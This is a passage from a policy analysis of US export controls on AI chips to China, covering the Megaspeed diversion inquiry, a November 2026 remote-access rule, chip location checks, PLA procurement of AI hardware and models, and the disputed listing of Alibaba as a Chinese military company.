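Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the police found server racks without their chips. This suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there, but it does not show where they went. Malaysia is checking whether companies re-exported chips from its territory.

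On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List. The official notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion, but does not state that any diversion took place. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules. Megaspeed says it complied with the rules and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

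Chips may reach excluded users through intermediaries in third countries. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

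Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections of its data centres, during which Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine certain boxes.

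The two positions are compatible, but a supplier that sees signs of hidden boxes has reason to suspect more than Huang conceded. McGuire complains that Huang could not or would not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. The Commerce and Justice departments jointly promised action against Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but did not say whether any had.

Even if every chip stayed in South-East Asia, Alibaba could still have used tens of thousands of Blackwells that no one could legally have sold it directly. Proof of smuggling would matter a great deal in court, but less for estimating how much computing power Chinese companies had.

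### The November 2026 rule

The US government acted against chip rentals on 16 November, during the scandal. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect three days later. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

Its main provision applies to overseas data centres. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so not asking is a poor defence. Officials will decide each application on its merits. The requirement also covers chips already abroad if their operator later starts serving such customers.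 Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) or about 330 B200s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of data centres whose networks let them share work as one unit.

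With 760 H200s, a company could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, or run 9,500 AI agents at the rate assumed earlier. It could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit with each one. It could not easily train one large model across those chips, but it could use them to answer questions or run agents as effectively as if all 7,000 were in one place. The rule therefore restricts training more than inference. It would cover deals on Megaspeed's scale. One of Megaspeed's agreements with Apex added 44,820 petaflops of capacity, about 60 times the limit if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

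The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the final user is. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are due monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor there cannot. Aivres would now need a licence to ship to Megaspeed even if Megaspeed were not blacklisted, but Aivres can still buy chips inside the United States.

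### Objections to the rule

These rules are hard to enforce. Data-centre operators must trace who owns each customer, directly or indirectly, and the Megaspeed case suggests that a change of ownership can easily defeat this check. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for users. Online retailers and social media companies run these systems on the same kinds of chip that train language models, so an operator would have to know both who its customer was and what the customer was using the chips to compute.

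The legal basis may also be open to challenge. Gibson Dunn argued that the January rule comes close to the limit of BIS's powers by making chip exports depend on who uses a cloud service, and the November rule relies on the same idea. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS explicit authority over remote access, but it had not become law when Gibson Dunn wrote. Morrison Foerster objects that the new rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legality of data centres that served Chinese customers before November.

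Legitimate operators in the five countries also face delays and paperwork, and chipmakers lose customers. Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls also push China to make its own chips sooner. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, estimates that if the United States closed off smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China makes itself. Rhodium combined the three measures in one scenario, so its estimate does not isolate the effect of the November rule.

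Whether chips reach excluded users also depends largely on the governments of the five countries. BIS has threatened them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls if they tolerate evasion. On the day of the announcement, Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law". It said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, and was discussing the details with Washington. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, because the country did not want to become a transit point for chips going to China. Indonesia was asking its industry how the rule would affect investment.

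### What location checks could show

Grunewald and Fist propose periodically checking that chips outside the United States are not in China. One way is to time a signal. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

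An operator can delay a chip's reply to a location check but cannot speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is, but not closer. To fake a location in Singapore, a smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip and use it on a machine there.

A late or missing response is much harder to interpret, because the chip may be in China, broken, switched off or on a slow network. The check would still help BIS decide where to send inspectors. If 2% of the 76,000 chips in a data centre stopped responding, BIS could ask to see those 1,500 or so chips instead of searching the whole building. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The defence bill before Congress would require companies to track their chips.

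Location checks cannot show who is using a chip. A rack in Johor passes even if it works all day for a customer in Shanghai, as does a licensed H200 in Hangzhou that a barred user has rented. Inspectors need other evidence of how chips are used. Cloud companies already keep billing records of chips and hours, but each company sees only its own customers. In research that Ansari reviews, software recognised AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Chips could also contain a tamper-resistant meter that counts their calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

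## What would the Chinese military do with more computing power?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants AI mainly to find targets and make decisions faster than its opponent. Chinese strategists divide its modernisation into three phases: modern machinery, then networks and data, and now AI, a phase they call "intelligentisation". In a war, the PLA would try to paralyse the other side by striking its sensors, communications and command posts, and AI would help to find these targets in large amounts of data. Pentagon analysts quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* judge that China is still developing the concepts and equipment to fight this way.

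Many of the Chinese military's computing tasks need only a few dozen chips. It depends on large numbers of chips mostly through the commercial AI models it uses.

### The purchase notices

The most detailed public evidence comes from notices in which PLA units invite companies to bid for work. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick the notices out of a larger collection, had the model translate them, and then read a large share themselves, checking against the Chinese text.

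The collection includes no secret purchases or major weapons systems, and its "AI-related" category is broad enough to include data storage and virtual-reality equipment. Most budgets are small and many deadlines are three to six months away, which suggests the projects are trials. Probasco and colleagues did not count the notices by task, so their study doesn't show whether the PLA wants sonar software more than drone software. They also withhold the documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading. A notice shows only what a unit wanted, and the unit may never have received it or it may not have worked.

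### Intelligence analysis and decision support

PLA units have asked for software that translates Ukrainian and English documents, transcribes foreign broadcasts live, recognises leaders' voices and predicts unrest from news and social media. Nearly all the computing here is inference, and reading text takes little computing power. People speak about 12,000 word-pieces an hour, so at the rate worked out earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, three H200s could process the transcripts of 100,000 hours of speech every day. The model needs more computing power when it has to reason about what it reads, for example by comparing each report with thousands of others.

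*Artificial Eyes*, by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, describes a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned Chinese defence institute proposed training a model on intercepted signals, reports from human agents and satellite images together. More chips would not solve the main problems PLA researchers see in such projects. They say they have too little suitable training text, partly because secrecy rules restrict what they can use. In June 2024, a group that had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence wrote that existing language models produce too much fabricated information to be used directly for this work.

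Decision support software suggests options to a commander or predicts their outcomes. Many armies are developing it, but the PLA has a special reason to do so because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. In an October 2025 review of Chinese military research papers, patents and tenders, published by BusinessWorld, Reuters said it could not verify the claim.

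The claim could be true even of a fairly small computer. If a model of DeepSeek-V3's design wrote 1,000 word-pieces about each scenario, it would have to produce about 208,000 a second, which would take at least 20 H200 chips. With 100,000 word-pieces of reasoning per scenario, the same job would need 2,000 chips. More chips would therefore allow deeper analysis, or the same analysis for more headquarters at once. But the answers also depend on what the software assumes about the enemy, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little experience of its own to test those assumptions against. CSET's researchers worry that commanders who rely on such systems could misread a crisis.

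### Drone groups

One notice was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. In one of the patents, Beihang University, known for its work on military aviation, uses DeepSeek to help a drone swarm decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying targets such as other drones.

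Drone software needs computing power both in training and in flight. Developers train it in simulation, where a virtual swarm repeats the same kind of mission and the software learns which choices succeed. This takes data-centre chips, perhaps on the scale of the 512 H800s used for three weeks to improve MiniMax-M1 by trial and error. In flight, each drone runs the finished software on a small, low-power chip that usually falls outside the controls on data-centre chips.

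A larger supply of H200s would let Chinese developers try more designs and train systems against more kinds of enemy behaviour. It would help little with recognising objects in camera images. Bresnick (2026) favours tighter controls but concedes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that much of this work does not need advanced chips.

### Watching the sea and space

American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. Many notices concern the sea, and several are for AI that recognises submarines from sonar recordings. Others are for forecasts of water temperature and salinity, which bend sound underwater, and for models of normal background noise, so that software can detect unusual sounds. One describes a worldwide system for inferring underwater conditions from satellite measurements of sea surface height and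 temperature.

Of the projects in the collection, these ocean projects most clearly need a lot of computing power. Probasco and colleagues found separate requests for storage and computing power to support them, because the models must process measurements from huge areas over long periods. Even with more computing power, the PLA would still need recordings of the submarines themselves.

In space, PLA units want to calculate satellites' orbits, detect when a satellite changes course and work out which way it is pointing. Enhancing blurred images of satellites takes more computing than following an orbit, which takes little. The space notices are short and vague, and Probasco and colleagues warn that "algorithm" in them may mean ordinary orbital mechanics, and that the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object a sensor detects.

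### Electronic warfare

Armies use electronic warfare to intercept or jam the other side's radio signals and protect their own. PLA units have asked for AI that finds and links enemy transmissions, interferes with satellite communications and resists jamming. One unit wanted software that could learn to analyse radio signals from roughly labelled examples, so that experts would not have to label every recording by hand.

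As with drones, most of the heavy computing happens before the battle, when developers train the software on recorded or simulated signals. A jammer cannot rely on a distant data centre during the battle, because it has to react within a fraction of a second and may have lost its link to headquarters. More data-centre chips would help the PLA update its software faster after an enemy changed its signals, provided the PLA had recordings of the new ones.

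### Weapons design by simulation

Engineers simulate weapons because real tests are expensive, slow or forbidden. To study a missile flying at more than five times the speed of sound, they use a program that divides the air around it into millions of small cells and calculates the pressure, temperature and speed in each over many short time steps. Halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many, and the time steps must also be half as long, so the simulation takes 16 times as much computing. With ten times as many chips, engineers could make the cells only about 44% narrower, or they could test ten designs in the time they now need for one.

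The US government restricted China's use of supercomputing for weapons before it controlled AI chips in general. In April 2021 it blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the chip designer Phytium, and the commerce secretary called supercomputing vital for nuclear and hypersonic weapons (SiliconANGLE, 2021). Radio Free Asia (2026) reported that one of the seven, the supercomputing centre in Jinan, was still getting Nvidia products in November 2026.

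The October 2022 rules also restrict American technology for Chinese supercomputers that exceed 100 petaflops, or 100 quadrillion calculations a second, at the 64-bit precision physicists normally use. About 1,500 H200s reach that limit in theory. Each Chinese internet company that reportedly received 10,000 H200s has more than six times the limit, although real simulations run well below the theoretical speed. The January rule forbids using those chips for weapons work, but they would be well suited to it.

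China has announced no nuclear test since 1996, so its designers rely on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. Their main laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, has been on the US blacklist since 1997. The Wall Street Journal found that the laboratory still obtained American chips at least a dozen times between 2020 and early 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans*. At least 34 of its research papers over a decade mentioned American chips, and nuclear experts judged that at least seven dealt with maintaining the stockpile. SAN, a news outlet, reports that many of the chips went to a group studying fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions.

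Much of this hardware was ordinary. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban* mentions Intel server processors and Nvidia GeForce graphics cards, which anybody could buy on Chinese shopping sites, and tenders from 2020 for machines with Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. The case is good evidence that a blacklist cannot keep small numbers of chips from a determined laboratory, but much weaker evidence about the effects of large exports, since the laboratory was already doing stockpile research with the chips it could buy from resellers.

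### Requests for American chips

The PLA can get American computing power directly, by buying or renting chips, or indirectly, by using a commercial model that a Chinese company trained on American chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reported hundreds of PLA notices since 2023 for American-designed AI hardware. Most of the PLA's attempts to get American compute were requests to buy chips outright.

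The table combines three of their examples with three deals by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. Reuters found the deals in Chinese records, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The university researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites but is not part of the PLA. It has been on the Entity List since 2001.

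| Date | Buyer | Hardware | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | PLA unit | 10 million core-hours, with V100s or A100s available | Not stated | Request |
| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | 16 H100s | Infrared and electromagnetic modelling | Request |
| July 2025 | PLA | Server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | Request |
| January 2026 | University's cybersecurity school | Rented servers with eight H200s each | Adapting AI models, reinforcement learning | Two contracts |
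| April 2026 | Another institute of the university | At least 24 rented A100s | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulation | Contract |
| October 2026 | University's management school | Two H200s | Not stated | Purchase |

The sixteen H100s were for modelling how objects appear to radar and heat sensors, which matters for hiding aircraft and for guiding missiles to them. The laboratory wanted to use language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. Language models do not calculate radar echoes, so the laboratory may have wanted them to write simulation code or sort the results, and sixteen chips are plenty for either task.

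McFaul and Bresnick suggest that the H20 server could be used to model weapons. It would be a poor choice for detailed physics, because an H20 does only about 1 trillion 64-bit calculations a second, compared with 67 trillion for an H200. It is much better at running an AI model inside a simulation. The 10 million core-hours are also a modest amount of computing. A core is one of the many calculating units in an ordinary processor, and about 100 servers with 96 cores each would deliver that amount in six weeks.

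The university's deals are firmer evidence because they went beyond requests. Its management school paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s, or roughly $65,000 a chip. That is about twice the price assumed earlier for legal sales, though the payment may have covered other equipment too. Under another contract, the cybersecurity school rented access for seven months for 441,700 yuan. If that covered one server running day and night, the price was about 11 yuan, or $1.60, per chip-hour, while DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per hour for a weaker chip. The controls seem to have made H200s expensive for this university to buy but not to rent.

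### From a request to a working system

The largest published count of records is in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It draws on more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name particular chips. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of these requests failed because no supplier could fill them, so "Acquiring" in the title is stronger than the count supports. The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* describes the 540 mentions as attempts to get chips.

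WireScreen also found contracts. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology awarded the biggest, worth about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 servers, or about $116,000 a server. Eight smuggled H100s alone could cost $400,000, so the servers probably had older chips or fewer of them. In another contract, the PLA's logistics force agreed to rent about $2.8 million worth of chip time from a commercial company. At $2 an hour, that would buy 1.4 million chip-hours, half of what DeepSeek-V3's final training took.

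The PLA's recorded demand is small compared with China's total stock of AI chips. If each of the 540 records had led to a delivery of 16 chips, the PLA would have received 8,640, about 0.3% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. Secret purchases and a few large clusters could make the true figure several times higher, but it would still be a small share. The PLA could fill orders like these without a million licensed H200s, although a larger civilian stock would make chips easier to rent or divert.

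A delivery also does not prove that the PLA has a working weapon. Reuters could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents it reviewed, and the PLA's deployments are secret. The strongest evidence of use comes from patents. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering applied to patent a system that detects targets in satellite or aerial images, which it said it had trained on A100s. But the university could have bought the chips before the United States banned their export to China in 2022.

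### Models trained on American chips

McFaul and Bresnick of CSET found PLA procurement notices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice was for a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, and others mentioned cyber training grounds and propaganda. Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen in only one.

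McFaul and Bresnick reason that commercial companies build China's best models, that many of these companies train on American chips, and that the PLA then uses the models. Restricting the companies' chips should also slow the PLA, even if the PLA never used an Nvidia chip itself. This argument fits the number of chips needed much better than one based on the PLA's direct purchases, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips and the PLA can copy the finished model at almost no cost.

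The argument is weaker for simple tasks such as translation, where an older model may be good enough, and for models that China can get elsewhere. The notice for sixteen H100s shows that chip controls can do little about published models, since DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model is adapted from Llama, which Meta trained in the United States and released for anyone to download. Better models should matter more for controlling many vehicles at once or planning an operation, where an error early in a long task can ruin the rest. CSET has announced separate studies of the PLA's requests for language models and for computing power, which should show how common these demanding uses are.

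### Does the PLA need American chips?

Nvidia says the Chinese military does not need American chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has argued that the People's Liberation Army "simply can't rely" on them because it would fear for its security. In January 2026 the company told Reuters that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its armed forces, "with millions to spare", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Nvidia had earlier said that the chips in military hands were small quantities of old, second-hand products that enabled nothing new and were of little use without support, software and maintenance.

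The claim of "millions to spare" is hard to believe if it means modern data-centre chips. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and the CNAS estimate put its output at the equivalent of 390,000 H100s. But Nvidia could still be right that the PLA has enough chips for its own machines. Five percent of 390,000 would be 19,500, more than twice the hypothetical 8,640 above.

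There are signs that the PLA is switching to domestic hardware. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes its growing use of Chinese AI. Cheung, who analysed several hundred PLA tenders over six months, told Reuters that in 2025 the military turned more often to contractors that claim to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's. Reuters could not independently confirm this. The Jamestown Foundation, the Washington research group that published the paper, cites a private company with PLA contracts worth tens of millions of yuan whose equipment is based mainly on Huawei chips. Many of the notices CSET collected also require domestic technology. However, WireScreen found that units often tried to put Nvidia processors into servers from approved Chinese brands, so this requirement does not always exclude American chips.

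Other evidence suggests that Chinese military researchers still prefer Nvidia. Over two years, the National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research, filed 35 patent applications that mentioned the A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Patents lag behind purchases, so the difference may partly reflect what the laboratories owned before the ban. But the H200s bought in October 2026 were neither old nor left over from before the controls. Huang's security argument also applies less to research than to weapons in the field, since a laboratory can keep its computers off the internet. Switching to Huawei would also require engineers to rework programs they had written for Nvidia's software.

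US government bodies mostly reject Nvidia's view. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military found that it still relied on American AI chips, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Huawei's and Cambricon's still trailed them (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) adds that export controls are keeping the PLA behind. Zhu Qichao, a senior PLA officer who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, was more cautious, telling Reuters in 2024 that the restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

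Huang was once certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, but he sounded less sure when House members questioned him for nearly 12 hours in December 2026, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. He mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall.

CSET's argument about models would hold even if the PLA switched entirely to Huawei, because a Huawei server can run a model that a company trained on Nvidia chips. The argument would fail only if Chinese companies could train equally good models on domestic chips. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, has already released a model trained on domestic chips, but Bresnick expects the country's leading developers to keep training on American chips, at least in the short term. He sees export controls as a way to gain time for the US military and does not expect them to stop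 China's military AI.

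## How does a civilian company's computing power reach the army and police?

Companies own most of China's AI chips, and the army's recorded purchases are tiny by comparison, so how much licensed chips would strengthen the army and police depends largely on how these companies are tied to the state. The state may own a company, have a contract with it, have a legal right to its help, or download a model the company has published. People call a company "state-linked" on the basis of any of these ties, though some give the state much more control than others.

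A state that owns a company can tell its managers to build a data centre for the army and replace them if they refuse. A contractor has to deliver only what it agreed to, and can turn down the next job. A law requiring companies to assist the state can bind those with neither state shareholders nor military contracts, but it changes little until officials invoke it. The army can also use a model that a company has published, even if the two have no dealings, and the company usually won't know.

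### Military-civil fusion

China's leaders have tried to connect military and civilian industry for decades. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy, military-civil fusion, in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence programme. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes two aims that matter for AI. The government wants civilian technology to reach the armed forces more easily and new suppliers to compete with the state-owned groups that have long dominated the defence industry. It has therefore tried, with mixed success, to make bidding for military work easier for civilian companies. Officials now use the term less in public, but the goals appear unchanged.

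The policy is better evidence that the Chinese government wants companies to serve the army than that every company already does. American critics of chip sales often treat it as proof that they all do, but a government that could get whatever it wanted from any company would have little need to reform its procurement rules, subsidise military suppliers and set up special industrial zones to attract them.

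### Who sells AI to the army?

McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA named the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. These notices identify the suppliers, whereas the purchase notices discussed earlier describe what units wanted. At least 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

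| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Stated value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies that declare no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Companies that declare no state ownership make up almost three-quarters of these suppliers. They won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the stated value, though around a fifth of their contracts list no price. The old defence groups still lead. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital was the only company without declared state ownership to win at least 20.

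CSET sorted the companies by what they reported about themselves, and it expects that many with no declared state ownership have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The study counts Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, as non-state, but a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. It has also sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, although the PLA has historically bought complete weapons only from state-owned companies.

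The study can't show that military-civil fusion produced these suppliers. Two-thirds of the companies without declared state ownership were founded after 2010, when China's whole technology industry was growing fast, and many would probably have existed without the policy. The notices also exclude secret contracts, and the notices from the first four months of 2023 are incomplete.

The average contract for these companies would buy three chips at the smuggler's price of $50,000, with almost nothing left for staff, so most of them cannot be supplying much computing power of their own. They sell drones, software and analysis. A small contractor that needs more computing power can rent chips from a cloud company or start from a published model. In either case, the computing power comes from a much larger company not named in the contract.

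### What can a list of banned companies do?

The US government controls trade with Chinese military suppliers largely by listing them by name, but such lists are hard to keep complete. In the CSET data, McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of non-state companies and research institutions were not under US sanctions. The study did not individually examine about 1,200 organisations because they won only one contract each. Many suppliers are small and new, so by the time officials have identified one, its owners may have started another.

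A change of ownership can also obscure a supplier's link to a company on the Entity List. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which has been on the list since 2019, reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners turned out to be iFlytek executives. A seller who checked only for a corporate parent would have found no link to iFlytek.

Blacklisting every organization that has ever won a contract would be possible but crude. Tsinghua University won seven contracts and East China Normal University won five, and both do a great deal of civilian research with foreign partners. One of East China Normal's contracts was for software that helps unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings, so the concern has some basis, but a ban on the whole university would mostly affect people with no part in that work.

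The January rule on H200 exports covers military end users whether or not they appear on a list, because the US definition includes any organisation whose activities are intended to support military uses. The rule therefore formally bars an unlisted drone contractor from using licensed H200s. But the definition sets no number of contracts above which a mostly civilian company counts as military, and enforcement depends on someone finding out about the contracts.

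### What can Chinese law force a company to do?

A company with no military contract may still have to help the state. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. According to the legal website China Justice Observer, intelligence agencies may also directly require any relevant organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation".

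This duty applies to intelligence work, so it doesn't oblige a company to write targeting software for a drone regiment. Military intelligence counts as intelligence work, but the law puts it under the Central Military Commission, separately from the civilian agencies, according to *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, an analysis on the Government of Canada's website. An army unit that wants computing power for other purposes needs a contract or another law. The law on national defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property once it has ordered a mobilisation, which in a war could presumably include data centres.

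Scholars disagree about how much the words "in accordance with the law" limit the duty. Gu Bin, a Chinese law professor, argued that they limit it to defensive work. The Diplomat (2019) replied that this concedes the main point, because people would still have to spy for the state in some circumstances. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, calls the obligations ill-defined and open-ended. The wording probably matters less than who interprets it. The Communist Party leads China's courts, so a company would have little chance of persuading a judge to block a request it thought unlawful.

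In a statement by the House Select Committee on China (2025), its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that companies cannot refuse at all. He said that Alibaba must give up customer data or face "serious consequences, just like Jack Ma did". Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's financial regulators in 2020, and days later the regulators halted the stock-market listing of its sister company, Ant Group. Although the case had nothing to do with intelligence, it suggests that the authorities can punish a company whether or not Article 7 applies, so the exact limits of the law may offer companies little protection.

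Even a government with this much power would find it easier to force a company to hand over data or do a small job than to supply a large amount of computing power. An employee can copy a customer database in an afternoon without customers noticing, but taking 5,000 chips for three months would mean turning away paying customers, and dozens of engineers would know about it. There is no well-known case of officials using the intelligence law to commandeer AI chips. The PLA can usually pay for what it wants, since thousands of organisations bid for army contracts.

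### The case against Alibaba

Alibaba is the hardest case because it runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, publishes the Qwen models and has a US licence to buy H200s. On 15 November 2025, the Financial Times reported that a White House memo accused the company of providing technical support for Chinese military "operations" against American targets. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*, the Financial Times could not independently verify the claims, and Alibaba called the report "completely false".

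The memo also alleged, in a passage quoted in Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025), that Alibaba gives the government and the PLA access to customers' internet addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records, along with "different AI-related services". These services could be anything from a chatbot for an army hospital to thousands of chips for analysing satellite pictures. It is unclear from the passage whether Alibaba supplied them under contract or under compulsion, or which units received them. Without these details, outsiders cannot judge how serious the allegation is or whether it is true. Two days later, Moolenaar nevertheless treated the report as confirmation of the committee's warnings.

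In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that requires it. The update added 65 entities, 48 of them subsidiaries of companies already listed, and removed ten, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The list now has 188 entries.

The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a short reason for listing each company, and the reasons vary widely. CETC is listed because a state commission directly owns and controls it. The drone maker JOUAV won 12 contracts in the CSET data and declares no state ownership, but the Pentagon describes it as directly affiliated with the PLA. The Pentagon also connects Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence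 service.

For Alibaba and the search company Baidu, the Pentagon cites only an "indirect" affiliation with the commission that manages state-owned companies and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its notice does not explain what either affiliation involves. It also mentions none of the allegations in the White House memo, so the listing does not confirm them.

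Alibaba sued later that month. It argues that it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the commission, and that the ministry only regulates it, as it regulates American companies in China. "A regulator is not an affiliate," Alibaba wrote in its petition, according to ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026). This is a good objection to the published reasons, because treating regulation as affiliation would cover almost every technology company in China. But the Pentagon may have unpublished evidence.

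On 26 October a federal judge in San Jose ordered the government to stop enforcing a related ban on Pentagon business with any company that lobbies for Alibaba (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting*, 2026). The listing remains in force. McCarthy (*Alibaba's U.S. Blacklisting Remains in Effect*, 2026) thinks the lawsuit is almost certain to fail because American courts leave judgements about foreign threats to the executive. The Chinese drone maker DJI lost a similar case in 2025 and is appealing. If McCarthy is right about the courts' deference, we would learn little from a Pentagon victory about what Alibaba does for the army.

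According to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*, the list's main direct effect is to bar the Pentagon from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies from 30 June 2026, with a ban on indirect contracts a year later. The list does not prohibit chip exports, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that companies trading with listed firms may also be subject to the export rules on military end users. The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a military company, but the Commerce Department has licensed it to buy chips on condition that no military user has access to them.

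### How DeepSeek's models reached the army

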